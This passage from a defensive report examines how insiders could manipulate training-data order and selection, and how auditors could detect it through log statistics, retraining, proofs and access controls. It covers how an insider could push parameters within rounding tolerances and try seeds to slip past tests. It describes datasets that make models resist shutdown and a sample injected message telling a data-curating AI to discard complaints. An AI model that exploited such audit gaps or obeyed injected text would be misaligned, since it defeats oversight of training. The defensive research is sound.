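Fang and colleagues also tested whether someone could forge a transcript by reordering data. The forger has a stolen model and wants to reach its exact parameters from a new starting point by training on genuine examples in a chosen order. The researchers tried one update on each example in the training set and measured whether it brought the forger's model closer to the stolen one. None did, either at the start or after 200 epochs of preparation. Averaging the examples in batches is unlikely to help.

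This result is no reason to worry less about the earlier ordering attacks. Reaching one exact point in a space of hundreds of thousands of dimensions is much harder than making a model worse, because a great many points give a worse model.

### When two machines disagree

Retraining rarely reproduces a checkpoint exactly, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the arithmetic. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Different GPUs add numbers in different orders. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by recomputing single updates of a small digit-recognition network.

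| Where they repeated the update | Largest distance from the original parameters |
|---|---|
| Same type of GPU, deterministic setting | 0 |
| Same type of GPU, normal setting | About 0.00000001 |
| Different type of GPU, normal setting | About 0.0000001 |
| Different type of GPU, deterministic setting | About 0.000001 |

They compared these rounding errors with the errors from data forging, in which someone replaces a batch in the record with other examples that have nearly the same gradient. An insider could try this to hide a replacement attack, by training on one batch and logging another. When the forger replaced every example, the error was at least 10,000 times larger than the rounding error in 32-bit and ordinary 16-bit training. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with coarser rounding, it was still about 100 times larger. Replacing a single example in a batch of 100 sometimes produced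 an error close to the rounding error in bfloat16.

A harmful batch should be easier to catch than these forgeries, because it has to move the parameters differently from the honest batch to do any harm. The danger is that an insider could push the parameters slightly at every update, each time by an amount just inside the tolerance. Over the company's 9,375 updates, independent rounding errors of that size would mostly cancel, adding up to about 97 times a single error (the square root of 9,375). If an insider made them all point the same way, they would add up to 9,375 times a single error. An auditor could look for this by checking whether the errors in different segments share a direction. Suliman and colleagues' largest network had fewer than 6 million parameters, so a company can't simply copy their tolerances for a language model.

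Removing the noise would be better than tolerating it, because the auditor could then demand an exact match, with no tolerance for an insider to exploit. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed it across three types of Nvidia GPU, for ResNet-50 and for a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. Their software computes in higher precision than it needs, rounds the intermediate results, and shares its rounding decisions with the auditor where necessary.

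### The price of a cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data or the model. Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. The survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system that takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one LoRA update of a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the update itself. At that speed, proving the company's 9,375 updates would take 13 to 27 days on one GPU, and probably longer, since its batches may hold more text than the tested ones.

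Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per update, which would cut the total to between two and three and a half days. Xia and colleagues note that the system's model size was not reported, so the two speeds may not be comparable. The system replaces some of the model's arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove, which raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 per cent. The proof fails if someone reorders the updates or uses a record from outside the committed dataset, and a verifier can check the final certificate in under 200 milliseconds. The system can also prove that the records in each batch belong to the dataset without revealing them.

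Other proofs of training don't cover the order of the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed model reaches a stated loss on text that an auditor supplies. The computation it requires doesn't grow with the length of training, which makes it attractive for large models. However, an insider who had reshuffled the data would still pass as long as the stated loss was correct.

The customer-service company has little need for these proofs. Its own auditors can read the data and the model, so they can check the log and retrain segments. Proofs are more useful to an outside customer who can't see either.

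### How many segments to recompute

Suppose a transcript has $N$ segments and an insider altered $k$ of them. An auditor who retrains $m$ segments, chosen at random, picks at least one altered segment with probability

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-k}{m}\bigg/\binom{N}{m}.$$

The table applies this to a run with 1,000 segments.

| Segments altered | Chance of finding at least one by retraining 50 | Segments to retrain for a 95 per cent chance |
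|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 10 | 40% | About 260 |
| 50 | 93% | 57 |

The middle row corresponds to an attack confined to one epoch out of 100, like Shumailov and colleagues' tenth-epoch attack. Retraining 260 segments takes about a quarter of the original run's compute. Their backdoor attack is even harder to catch this way, because its few attack batches could all fit in one segment. The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises an altered segment after retraining it, but whether the auditor can do so depends on the tolerance.

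Recomputing the order takes no training, so the auditor doesn't have to sample. A laptop could regenerate all 600,000 positions in the company's run in seconds and compare them with the log. If the log is accurate, this finds every departure from the planned order, including a single swapped conversation. The auditor needs to retrain only to test whether the log is accurate. The company will therefore usually get more protection from denying the loader engineer control of the log than from retraining a few more segments.

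### Biased rules and orders that adapt

These checks show that a run followed its rule, but the rule may be harmful. If the rule puts the refund conversations last, an accurate log will match it, and Akgül and colleagues' system would produce a valid proof. Their system can also enforce quotas, such as a maximum share for each topic per epoch. Quotas limit what a biased rule can do if someone other than the rule's author sets them.

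A biased pool passes in the same way, because the data team makes its selection before the company freezes the dataset. The company could commit earlier by hashing the whole archive of two million conversations before any filtering. An auditor could then rerun the filters and confirm that they produce the 200,000 conversations in the training set. This would expose the removal of a conversation by hand, but not a filter designed to remove good refund answers. It also can't show that the archive was complete when it was hashed. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their protocol and note that election audits leave this question to a separate check.

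Some training methods choose the next examples based on how the model is doing, so nobody can compute the order in advance. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their method for this reason. If the data arrive in large blocks, the developer can derive a new seed for each block. For prioritised replay, a developer could fix the random numbers beforehand and log every priority before each draw. An auditor could then recompute the draws from the logged priorities without any training.

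The priorities come from the model, so checking them means rerunning it on saved checkpoints, which again introduces rounding errors. Two conversations with almost equal losses may swap places in the order on a different GPU. The auditor has to accept some of these swaps, and an insider could use that allowance to order near-ties in whichever way does the most harm.

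## Testing logs, selected data and trained models for interference

An auditor can recompute the data order of a training run only if someone fixed it in advance. Many runs leave a log but no committed seed, and even a sound seed doesn't help when the auditor suspects the filter that produced the dataset. In these cases, the auditor has to judge whether the logged order looks random, whether the selected data have an effect that people reading them would miss, and whether the model performs worse than it should.

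### Counting examples in a batch log

If the rule is that every example appears once per epoch, the first test is to look for repeated examples, which requires no statistics. One version of the backdoor attack by Shumailov and colleagues used ten batches of 32 genuine images. In an epoch of 50,000 images drawn without replacement, repeating those 320 images would break the rule 320 times, and a single repeat would be enough to prove a violation.

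Some samplers draw with replacement, which means that every draw comes from the whole dataset and repeats are normal. In 50,000 draws from $n = 50{,}000$ images, about 37 per cent of the images never come up. The number of distinct images has these values:

$$\text{mean} \approx n(1 - e^{-1}) \approx 31{,}606, \qquad \text{standard deviation} \approx \sqrt{n(e^{-1} - 2e^{-2})} \approx 70.$$

Suppose images are sampled with replacement, and an insider uses 320 of an epoch's draws to repeat images that the epoch already contains. About 37 per cent of those draws would otherwise have produced a new image, so the number of distinct images falls by about 118. That is 1.7 standard deviations, and roughly one honest epoch in 22 falls at least as far below the mean, so the interference is barely noticeable. If images were sampled without replacement, the same repeats would be certain proof of interference.

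The auditor should therefore check the highest count too. If the insider served the same 32 images in all ten batches, each would appear ten extra times. Without interference, some image appears ten or more times in only about one epoch in 180.

Repeated draws can also reveal bias when a log covers a small part of a huge pool. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025), which evaluates programs that draw random solutions to logical formulas, treats both too many and too few repeats as signs of a biased sampler. For example, 10,000 draws with replacement from 10 million documents should produce about five matching pairs. If somebody has restricted the sampler to a tenth of the pool, the log should contain about 50, and the auditor doesn't need to know which tenth.

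### The mix of classes in each batch

In the most damaging of Shumailov and colleagues' tenth-epoch attacks, each batch contained images from only one class. If ten classes are equally common, each of the 31 images after the first in a batch of 32 has a one in ten chance of matching the first image's class. A random batch therefore has a single class with probability $10^{-31}$, so one such batch is enough to rule out a random shuffle.

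Subtler changes show up only across many batches. Suppose 20,000 of the customer-service company's 200,000 conversations concern refunds. Each tenth of an epoch should contain about 2,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 40. If the loader engineer moves an extra 200 into the last tenth, the average batch of 64 there has 7.0 refund conversations instead of 6.4. Nobody would notice that difference in any one batch, but the total for that tenth is five standard deviations above the expected number.

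To test all the tenths or all the topics at once, the auditor can use Pearson's chi-square test, one of several that Prabhu and colleagues describe. It compares the observed counts $O_i$ with the expected counts $E_i$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}.$$

An auditor who runs many tests will get false alarms. If each of the company's 9,375 batches has a 1 per cent chance of failing by accident, about 94 will fail even if nobody has interfered. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, but this makes each test less sensitive. An auditor who checks 20 topics in every tenth of three epochs runs 600 tests, and can flag a result only if it deviates by about 3.8 standard deviations. An insider who tried 1,000 seeds to push refunds towards the end would reach only about 3.2 and pass the test.

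### Patterns between batches and between epochs

The attackers in Shumailov and colleagues' paper ordered data by loss, so the auditor should check whether the loss of one batch predicts the loss of the next. Losses recorded during training fall as the model learns, so neighbouring batches have similar losses even in an honest run. It is better to score every conversation with one fixed model, such as the public model that training started from. Under a random shuffle, the correlation between successive batches' losses should be close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.018 for the company's 3,125 batches per epoch. Sorting batches by loss in either direction brings the correlation close to 1. The rules that alternate between high and low extremes bring it close to −1, so a test for positive correlation alone would miss them.

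If the insider also grouped similar conversations in the same batches, the spread of the batch averages would be more than the expected one-eighth of the spread of single conversations.

The auditor should also compare epochs with each other. An epoch of the company's run puts about 6.3 million pairs of conversations in the same batch, and after a fresh shuffle only about 2,000 of those pairs should share a batch again in the next epoch. If someone is replaying stored batches, all 6.3 million pairs will. Tests of a single epoch can't detect this. One of the four data orders in LeDoux's arithmetic experiment was a random shuffle reused in every epoch. Each epoch looked random on its own, but the model reached 99.5 per cent accuracy in under 700 epochs, while fresh shuffles left it at 0.30 per cent after 5,000. Reusing the order helped in that experiment, but an insider could use the same repetition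 to do harm.

### Innocent reasons for a strange log

A single-class batch proves that the order wasn't random, but not that anybody meant harm. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) reports that a search of public code found about 10,800 files that shuffle a dataset before batching it, and 290 that batch it before shuffling. If the dataset is sorted by class, batching first produces single-class batches by accident. It also keeps the same examples together in every epoch, as a replay of stored batches would.

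*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) concludes that standard tests such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, can't reliably tell forged batches from real ones. How often examples appear together in a batch depends on how programmers implemented the sampler, so there is no single distribution of honest batches to test against.

The auditor can run a reviewed copy of the loader with 1,000 fresh seeds, without training anything, and compute the same statistics for each simulated log rather than rely on a textbook distribution. If the real log is more extreme than all of the simulated ones, the loader's ordinary quirks don't explain it. For a dataset of this size, the simulations should take little computation.

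The auditor shouldn't assume that the software's makers have thoroughly tested its random number generators. Prabhu and colleagues found no machine-learning framework that ran a full set of statistical tests on its generators. Most frameworks check little more than that the same seed gives the same output. NIST advises that even passing such tests doesn't certify a generator.

### Comparing a subset with its pool

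A filter is meant to make the chosen records differ from the pool they came from. An auditor who doubts the selection should therefore compare the two on properties that the stated rule has no reason to affect.

Suppose staff resolved the problem in 70 per cent of the refund conversations in the company's archive. A random selection of 20,000 refund conversations would include about 14,000 resolved ones, with a standard deviation of 61. If the data team's selection has 13,400, the shortfall is nearly ten standard deviations, which is too large to be chance. A legitimate filter might still explain it, for example if the filter removes short conversations and easily resolved refunds tend to be short. With so many records, almost any filter will produce some differences of this kind. The auditor can compare conversations of similar length and quality score, and if resolved refunds are still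 under-represented, the stated rule doesn't explain the shortfall.

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) studies a related problem, in which a company gives an auditor a hand-picked sample and claims it is random. The auditor compares the model's outputs on the sample with its outputs on the full dataset, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test among others. With any such comparison, an insider who knows what the auditor measures can keep that measurement normal and skew something else.

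Logit-linear selection, which keeps the records that a hidden instruction makes a model favour, might pass every comparison of topics and lengths. An auditor who guessed the instruction could easily catch it by scoring the archive against that instruction. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth averages 1.8 standard deviations above the archive's mean, while 200,000 records chosen at random would average within about 0.005 standard deviations of it. The company could run this test on a hundred instructions it fears, such as "always agree with the customer". A high score still wouldn't prove sabotage, because a legitimate quality filter may also favour agreeable staff.

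### Whether readers can predict the effect

If nobody can guess the instruction, someone could instead read the data and predict what it will teach. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works. Its 6,575 small datasets, most with about 150 questions and answers, each made a language model show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. One dataset consists of unemotional everyday questions, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

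They then asked machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of these datasets, and analysed the answers of the 21 who passed an attention check.

| Who predicted | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the behaviour it was built to cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model | 86% | 57% |

Random guessing does so well in the middle column because many of the datasets caused several behaviours. This also somewhat inflates the frontier model's score, because when it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 per cent of the datasets in the test caused. Across the whole collection, three AI auditors all missed the intended behaviour for 20 per cent of the datasets, even though they could choose from a list of eight, which a real auditor would not have.

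Most of these datasets contain text that a language model wrote or rewrote for the purpose, but an insider who only selects data can't write or change text. The exception is logit-linear selection, which Ye and colleagues used to choose 150 records from 50,000 for each behaviour. Only four of the eight resulting datasets passed their checks. Selection and other subliminal methods worked better for preferences, such as favouring academic careers, than for open-ended behaviours. Ye and colleagues used ordinary data with one response per question, like the company's. The method's inventors expected weaker effects on such data, and the result fits that expectation, although one small subset per behaviour is a limited test.

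Training data can have unexpected effects without an attacker. Ye and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic found that a dataset of business skills had made its Claude Opus 4.7 model more dishonest. The effects in their own experiments were often modest, and some disappeared when they trained on the same data again, so a single trial run can miss a real effect.

### Recovering a hidden instruction

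SALVE, the method that Hu and colleagues developed, searches for the instruction instead of relying on a reader to guess it. It works in three steps:

1. Put a block of adjustable numbers where the system prompt would go, and tune them until the model fits the dataset as well as possible. The model's own parameters stay fixed.
2. Ask the same model to repeat its system prompt in words.
3. Build the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the four versions that best help the model fit a sample of the data.

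The simplest case is data that a model wrote under a hidden instruction. No other instruction can make those responses more probable on average, so the best-fitting prompt should resemble the original. In tests on lists of numbers written by a model told to love a particular animal, SALVE identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method with the same first two steps identified it in 17, and seven methods without those steps never did.

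Hu and colleagues then applied SALVE to the preference pairs they had selected to teach sycophancy or misalignment. They ran it three times for each of five models, and a separate language model read each recovered prompt and predicted how the data would change behaviour. For almost every model, at least one run produced a prompt from which the separate model could identify the trait. One began "Imagine you're a malevolent AI". As a check for false positives, they also ran SALVE on random pairs from the same pool. These runs almost always produced generic prompts, and the separate model's success rate was close to zero.

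The recovered prompts need careful reading because one that correctly described sycophancy also included unrelated remarks about carbohydrates, and others reflected tendencies of the model that produced them. SALVE also recovered animal preferences from data that barely changed the models trained on it, so a positive result shows that the data contain a trace of an instruction, not that the model will learn to follow it.

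For the preference data, the first step took two passes through 25,000 pairs. The search then scored about 130,000 pairs. Scoring a pair takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so the search roughly doubled the total. That amount is practical for fine-tuning. But Hu and colleagues tested only data that they had built to contain a hidden effect, and they warn that a single prompt may capture only the most prominent effect. On the company's data, SALVE might well return "You are a polite customer-service agent" and miss a shortage of good refund answers.

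Data that passes every screen can still cause harm, so the company should also test the trained model.

### Checking whether a log belongs to a model

The fading memory that Choi and colleagues' test relies on is still detectable in a finished model, which fits later training examples slightly better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* to show that one model descends from another. They measure the probability the model assigns to each training example, compare it with an independent model's to allow for texts that are easy to predict, and correlate the result with the example's place in the training order. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance was at most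 about 1 in 100 million.

An auditor could use the same correlation to check a log. If the loader engineer invented the logged order, it should not correlate with how strongly the model memorized each example. This test needs no checkpoints, unlike replaying a transcript, but it can confirm only the broad order and would miss a swap between nearby batches. Its p-values are exact only if the true order was random. If somebody sorted the data by topic, the model might assign late examples higher probabilities because of their topic rather than their position.

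### Retraining on an independent order or subset

The company can test for harm directly by retraining. As in the earlier estimates of harm, it trains reference models on fresh random orders or on random subsets of the archive. It then has to decide how far the suspect model could fall short of the reference models through normal variation alone.

The usual error bar on a test score is too narrow for detecting interference because it reflects only the choice of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that this choice gave a margin of 3.4 percentage points either way on a 1,000-question benchmark, while changing only the training seed caused roughly twice as much variation. A five-point drop would therefore look significant against the usual error bar even though it is within the ordinary variation between training seeds.

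Suppose a score follows a bell curve across honest runs. With $k$ reference runs whose scores have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the suspect's score $x$ gives the statistic

$$t = \frac{m - x}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/k}}.$$

The table shows how many standard deviations below the mean the suspect must fall for the overall chance of a false alarm to be 5 per cent.

| Reference runs | One score, chosen in advance | Any of 20 scores |
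|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

If the refund score varies by one point between honest runs, the company can detect a drop of 2.3 points with five reference runs, provided it decided beforehand to check refunds. If it instead searches 20 topics for anything unusual, the drop must reach 6.1 points to be detected. Checking only refunds easily catches the 3.2-point loss from the worst of 1,000 seeds, but searching all 20 topics narrowly misses it even with 20 reference runs. Each reference run costs as much as the original, so 20 of them multiply the company's training bill by 21.

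The mean and standard deviation must exclude the suspect run. Van der Wal and colleagues call a run an outlier if it falls more than two standard deviations from its group's mean, which worked for their groups of ten. In a group of five that includes the suspect run, no run can be that far out, because an extreme value shifts the mean towards itself and increases the standard deviation.

The reference runs also have to be independent. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports a bug that would ruin this comparison. Each run had a different seed, but the seed never reached the data loader's shuffle, so every run saw the data in the same order. If the company made that mistake, its reference models would inherit the engineer's harmful order and do just as badly, and the suspect model would look normal. Comparing the first few batches in each log is enough to catch this.

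Giving the reference models the suspect model's starting parameters helps by removing one source of variation, though perhaps not a large one. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when the starting parameters changed too.

A bad result isn't enough to blame anyone, because runs sometimes fail without sabotage. Interference can also go undetected when the result is good, since retraining can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the tests or a bias that was already in the archive.

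### Cheaper comparisons for large runs

*Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that retraining large language models to measure seed variation is too expensive. One alternative is to repeat only the end of training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes finishing a 1.6-billion-parameter model three times from the 90 per cent point, each time on separate data. The average score varied by only 0.1 points, though scores on some individual tests varied by more than a point. Three repeats use about 30 per cent as much compute as a full run. They can't reveal interference in the first 90 per cent, because all three models share that part of training, and for the same reason they probably understate how much complete runs differ.

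Another option is to repeat short stretches of training from different points in the run. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) send the same checkpoint to several cloud providers, and each provider trains it for a while with its own random seed. Honest providers return models that behave alike, so a model with a backdoor stands out. In an image experiment where half of the 16 providers inserted backdoors, the method identified 99.6 per cent of the malicious providers. Jia and colleagues argue that a backdoor made by reordering clean data would stand out too, but they didn't test one.

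The added computation depends on how much of the run the client repeats. Suppose the client divides a run into 45 stretches and has three providers each train the same five. This adds 22 per cent to the computation and has an 11 per cent chance of including an attack confined to one update. The method assumes that the providers don't collude. Since they all train on the dataset the client sends, a harmful selection by the client's own data team would affect every provider's model in the same way, and none would stand out.

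## Dividing control over the pipeline among people and systems

Statistical tests and retraining can only find interference after it has happened. A company can make interference harder by dividing access so that no one person can both change the data selection and hide the change. Recent incidents at AI developers show what kinds of access insiders have misused.

### What happened at ByteDance

In August 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with colleagues' training runs. An internal notice that November accused Tian of writing and altering code to attack a research project in June and July because of a grievance over how the team shared resources, according to 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026). ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) but said the interference had not affected its official projects, according to TechNode (2024).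 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) describes a court ruling, seen by Bloomberg, that ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and forfeit all wages. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

The press accounts of the notice and the ruling don't mention data loading or seeds. Tian gave a narrower account in an October 2026 podcast, which 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) summarises. Tian admitted using a GPT-written program to stop or freeze another intern's jobs about five times in ten days, but denied poisoning anything.

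Within a day, five named former colleagues published a very different account. According to Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026), they allege that the sabotage lasted from March to July 2024 and included changes to the optimiser, communication between machines and PyTorch's distributed sampler, which divides the data among workers. The altered sampler allegedly took its seed from the clock instead of a fixed number. This is one side's account, and Tian had not publicly responded to the technical details by mid-October. 凤凰网科技 looked into three of the witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on the video project concerned. They therefore probably saw the disruption, but this doesn't confirm their claims about the code.

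The documentation for one such sampler, the Kempner Institute's *Sampler*, makes it possible to work out what the alleged change would do. Normally all the workers shuffle the dataset with the same seed, and each takes a different share of the result. With four workers, the first takes positions 1, 5, 9 and so on. The shares don't overlap, and together they cover the whole dataset. If $N$ workers each used a different seed, they would take their shares from different shuffles, and the chance that nobody picked a given example in an epoch would be

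$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{N}.$$

That is 32 per cent for four workers and 37 per cent for a hundred. Other examples would appear two or more times. A single epoch of such shuffling is unlikely to explain Z Finance's claim that some examples appeared dozens of times, though repeats could build up over many epochs or restarts.

The alleged change amounts to replacement, so this would be the first known allegation of a selection attack at a real developer. But the selection would still be random and wouldn't push the model in any particular direction. The change would probably harm the investigation most, because engineers couldn't replay a failed run to find the cause. Counting deliveries would have exposed the change within one epoch.

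Even if the colleagues are right, the case is little evidence of how much damage data selection can do. Somebody who can rewrite the optimiser has much more power than an insider who controls only data selection, and nobody can separate the sampler's effect from that of the other changes.

### Deleted files and a hidden recorder

IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that an algorithm engineer was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison in Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. The engineer deleted 89 terabytes of company data over 17 hours to free space for private work, according to 华龙网's *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026). An AI-generated brief, DoNews' *北京首例破坏AI模型案宣判*, adds that the engineer had logged in to a disused cluster without permission and that the data belonged to another department.

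Nothing suggests that this engineer wanted to shape a model. But anyone who can delete records can choose which ones remain, which is a crude form of subset selection. The deletion also ran for 17 hours, at an average of about 1.5 gigabytes a second, which left plenty of time for an automatic alarm to stop it.

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the engineer had no authority to enter the room, and OpenAI had no indication of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data. A court later released the engineer on a $1 million bond, and on 3 December prosecutors were trying to revoke that release, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

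The OpenAI case concerns physical access and conversation and has no known link to data selection. A recording could still help an outsider plant documents if the people in the room discussed how the company scores and filters its data. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls limit what insiders can learn and take away, but an insider who controls data selection doesn't need to take anything out of the company.

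### Five controls, roughly from cheapest to dearest

The control that takes the least effort is requiring a second person to approve every change to the samplers, filters, mixture weights and seeds. This prevents any one engineer from changing the selection rule alone, and the reviewer often needs only a few minutes to read a change.

Review covers only submitted changes. Former colleagues at ByteDance say the altered sampler was in the copy of PyTorch installed on a training machine, where a reviewer of the team's own code would not have seen it. The training program should start only if the installed software's hash matches that of the reviewed version. An administrator of that machine could still replace both the software and the check.

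RNGGuard, a tool from Prabhu and colleagues, could make this review easier. It scans a library's source code for functions that use random numbers, then replaces insecure ones with secure versions while the program runs. The scan could show a reviewer where a seed might matter. But a secure generator doesn't stop anyone from sorting the data after the shuffle or from trying seeds until one gives the result they want.

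The next control is to give the dataset, the loader, the scheduler and the audit log separate owners. The loader's owner then can't edit a record or rewrite the evidence of what the loader delivered. Suppose each of 12 engineers independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious. If all 12 control both the loader and the log, the chance that at least one is malicious, and so could interfere and hide it, is about 1.2 per cent. If three control the loader and three others control the log, the attack needs a malicious person in each group, and the chance falls to about 1 in 110,000.

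That figure holds only if people turn malicious independently, which they don't if an intelligence service recruits two colleagues or one persuades the other. Duddu and colleagues point out that attackers with different aims can also have reasons to cooperate, such as selling each other information or sharing costs. An administrator with full rights over the machines may also be able to act as all four owners.

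Signed provenance records take more work because somebody has to manage the keys. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. Each filtering or mixing step would produce a signed record of its input list, program version, settings and output list. An insider could then no longer swap in a different list after approval and later deny it. The former colleagues also allege that the altered ByteDance files kept their old modification dates. A signed hash would have shown that those dates were misleading.

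A signature shows which key holder selected the data, but not whether the selection was fair. If a member of the data team leaves out good answers about refunds and signs the result, the signature still correctly identifies who made the selection.

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or remove old ones. It has to be stored outside the control of the people whose actions it records, so they can't erase the evidence. But someone who controls the program that writes the entries can still write false ones.

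Someone outside the team also needs to read the logs. The former colleagues say engineers spent more than two months on round-the-clock shifts looking for the fault, while Tian attended the daily meetings and could learn where they would look next. The colleagues also say login records later showed that only Tian and the machine's own users had logged in during the relevant period. If that is right, an outsider with those records might have narrowed the search much sooner.

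Time-limited access to queues is probably the most expensive of the five, because someone has to be available to grant it at any hour. An operator asks for permission to pause a job or change its priority, and the permission lapses after, say, two hours. Operators then have no standing power to rearrange jobs, and if the company applies the same rule to logins, it also closes off forgotten clusters like the one in Beijing. An operator can still delay safety training during an approved window. The loader engineer can slow batches without using the queue, and anyone who can edit the automatic scheduler's rules doesn't need permission to rearrange jobs.

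### What official guidance covers

Official guidance recommends most of these controls, but as defenses against other attackers. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks comes closest to addressing data selection in its mention of random number generators.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *AI Data Security* with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to track where data came from, sign revisions and keep an append-only ledger of changes to the data. Such a ledger would record an edited conversation but not a reshuffled epoch, because reshuffling doesn't change the data. The guidance also warns of sampling bias and duplicate records, but it doesn't describe an attacker who controls the sampler.

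*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research institute RAND, defines five security levels for AI developers. Each level describes the attackers a developer could probably stop, from amateurs at level 1 to top-priority operations by the most capable states at level 5. Level 3 is the first to include insiders. The levels measure protection against theft of the weights, so a developer could in principle reach a high level and still let a single engineer pick the seed.

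SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard for showing that nobody has tampered with software between its source code and the finished program. In version 1.2 (2025), the highest level for source code requires two people to review each change, and the higher levels for building software require signed provenance. Samplers and filtering scripts are software, so SLSA can protect them even though it was not designed for training data.

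A developer could go further and treat the dataset as the finished product. The provenance record would list the archive and filters as inputs, and the seed and mixture weights as external parameters. An auditor would then know exactly which choices produced the training set, but not whether those choices were good.

None of the four documents lists control over sampling order as an attacker capability, so a company that follows all of them should still write its own threat statement for data selection.

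### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent that can edit pipeline code, choose records or launch jobs has the same powers as an employee with those permissions. Google has already used an AI-written rule to decide how computing jobs share its machines. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, had produced the rule, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. The code was simple enough for engineers to read, and there is no sign that the rule has caused any harm.

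An agent can exceed its role without a hostile aim. In *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, Schuett (2026) uses OpenAI's accidental intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, to argue that traditional security controls aren't enough for software that can improvise with legitimate credentials. A login check can't show whether an agent is using its permissions for its assigned task.

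Agents that curate data can also be manipulated by the material they judge. A customer could write a message telling any AI that reads it to keep the conversation and discard similar complaints. If the agent obeys, an outsider with no access to the pipeline gains some power over subset selection. It would be safer to have the agent score each conversation separately and have fixed, reviewed code use the scores to decide which conversations to keep. A hidden instruction could then distort the score of the conversation that contains it, but not remove the others.

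The five controls need some changes for agents:

- An agent should have its own account, so that the log separates its actions from those of the engineer who started it.
- Its permissions should end with the task. An agent that fixes a bug in the loader has no need to choose seeds or change queue priorities.
- A second copy of the same model is a poor second reviewer, because both copies may share a flaw or a backdoor. A person should approve the few files that determine data selection.
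- The log should include the agent's instructions and everything it read, as well as its commands, because an investigator may need them to find out why it made a change.

Agents can also help the defender. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, a frontier model predicted the effects of training datasets better than human researchers did, so an agent with read-only access could be a useful extra reviewer. OpenAI said it used its own models to work out where the recording device came from and who planted it.

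### Controls for the loader engineer

The table assigns a control to each power in the threat statement for the customer-service company's loader engineer. It applies if a second person reviews the loader code, the training program checks the installed copy against the reviewed version, and the engineer can't log in to the training machine during the run.

| Power | Control | Who operates it | What the engineer can still do |
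|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the seed | A public beacon sets the seed after the data team freezes the dataset | Someone outside the project | Cause a crash, though a restart keeps the same seed |
| Reordering and reshuffling | The training program recomputes the planned order and checks each batch before using it | Maintainers of the training program | Propose a harmful ordering rule and try to get it through review |
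| Replacement | The same check, and a count of exactly three deliveries per conversation | Maintainers of the training program | Propose a rule that changes the planned counts |
| Slowing delivery | An alarm when batches arrive late | Cluster operators | Cause delays too short to set off the alarm |

The program checks each batch against the planned order before the update, so it can stop before a wrong batch affects the parameters. If the company compares the log with the plan only after training, it can reject a damaged model but loses the whole run. The engineer could deliver wrong batches on purpose to keep stopping the run, but every stop would be evidence of a problem in the loader.

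Short delays matter little because they only make the run slightly longer.

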